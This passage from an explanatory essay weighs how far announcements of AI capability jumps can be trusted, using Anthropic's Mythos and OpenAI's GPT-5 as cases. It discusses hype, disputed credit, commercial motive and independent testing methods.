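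The jump most likely has an ordinary cause. Anthropic described Mythos in the leaked drafts as larger than Opus, and *I suspect OpenAI and Google would have been responsible* lists its price as $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times that of Opus. The size and price together fit scaling well, though a high price could also reflect scarce capacity. In the system card, Anthropic attributes the gains it could identify to human research and says it cannot give details publicly. A new recipe and a larger model could both have contributed, and the published evidence does not show how much each did.

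### Promises that outrun the product, and disputed credit

GPT-5 shows how publicity can make real progress look like failure. Before and during its launch in August 2025, Sam Altman encouraged very high expectations, comparing the model to an expert with a doctorate in any subject. Futurism later called it "a major letdown" that fell well short of OpenAI's promises. Lichtenberg (2025) reports in *‘It’s almost tragic’* that Altman said the company had "totally screwed up" the release. Some of the anger was about OpenAI removing older models that customers liked.

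Yet on the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, GPT-5 improved on GPT-4.5 by slightly more than GPT-4.5 had improved on the original GPT-4. People were disappointed because GPT-5 fell short of what was promised, which is a poor guide to how much it improved on its predecessor.

A result can also be sound while people argue about who deserves credit for it. Suppose a company announces that its model helped discover an enzyme, and a university group replies that it had already shared its findings with the model. If the group is right, the discovery is still valid, but it is weaker evidence of the model's ability, because completing a line of research from other people's findings is easier than starting one.

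In the first weeks of testing Mythos, some Anthropic employees claimed that it had made major research contributions on its own. When the company investigated, it found that each contribution was real but smaller than it had seemed, or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic published these findings in the system card, although a more impressive account would have been better advertising.

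### Motive and truth

A company can profit from a true claim, so a commercial motive doesn't make an announcement false. But a strong motive makes the announcement weak evidence, because the company is likely to announce a breakthrough whether or not it has one. As an invented example, suppose a laboratory would announce a "step change" 90% of the time when it had one and 60% of the time when it did not. The announcement then multiplies the odds of a real step change by only 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. If a real step change would pass an independent test 80% of the time and an ordinary model would pass 10% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds by eight.

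The critics have commercial interests too. AISLE and Semgrep sell security tools that compete with Mythos, and *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* notes that Schneier, who cited AISLE's work, apparently advises the company. Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance between AI safety narratives and measured* recounts Altman's complaint about "fear-based marketing", but OpenAI also withheld a cybersecurity model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, from the general public. As with Anthropic, none of this makes the critics' arguments wrong.

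To find out whether a jump is real, an outside tester should run the old model, the new one and the best rival with the same harness and budget, and publish every attempt. AISI did much of this for Mythos. For claims about finding vulnerabilities, the tester should also include already-patched code, count false alarms before any filtering, and run existing security tools on the same code. Some of that code should be unlike popular open-source software, because Schneier and Lie expect models to do worse on industrial controllers and medical devices.

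Anthropic gave outsiders another way to check its unpublished findings. For each of several reports, it posted a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the document, and it promised to release the documents within 135 days of notifying the software's makers. A match proves that Anthropic had the finding when it posted the hash, but it doesn't show how many of the thousands of other reports are sound.

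Settling a dispute over credit requires a dated record of what people gave the model and, ideally, a second run without their unpublished findings. The cause of a jump in capability is harder to establish from outside. Even a perfect test of Mythos would not show how much of its ability came from size and how much from Anthropic's private research. Outsiders could work that out only if Anthropic published the model's training compute and pretraining loss.
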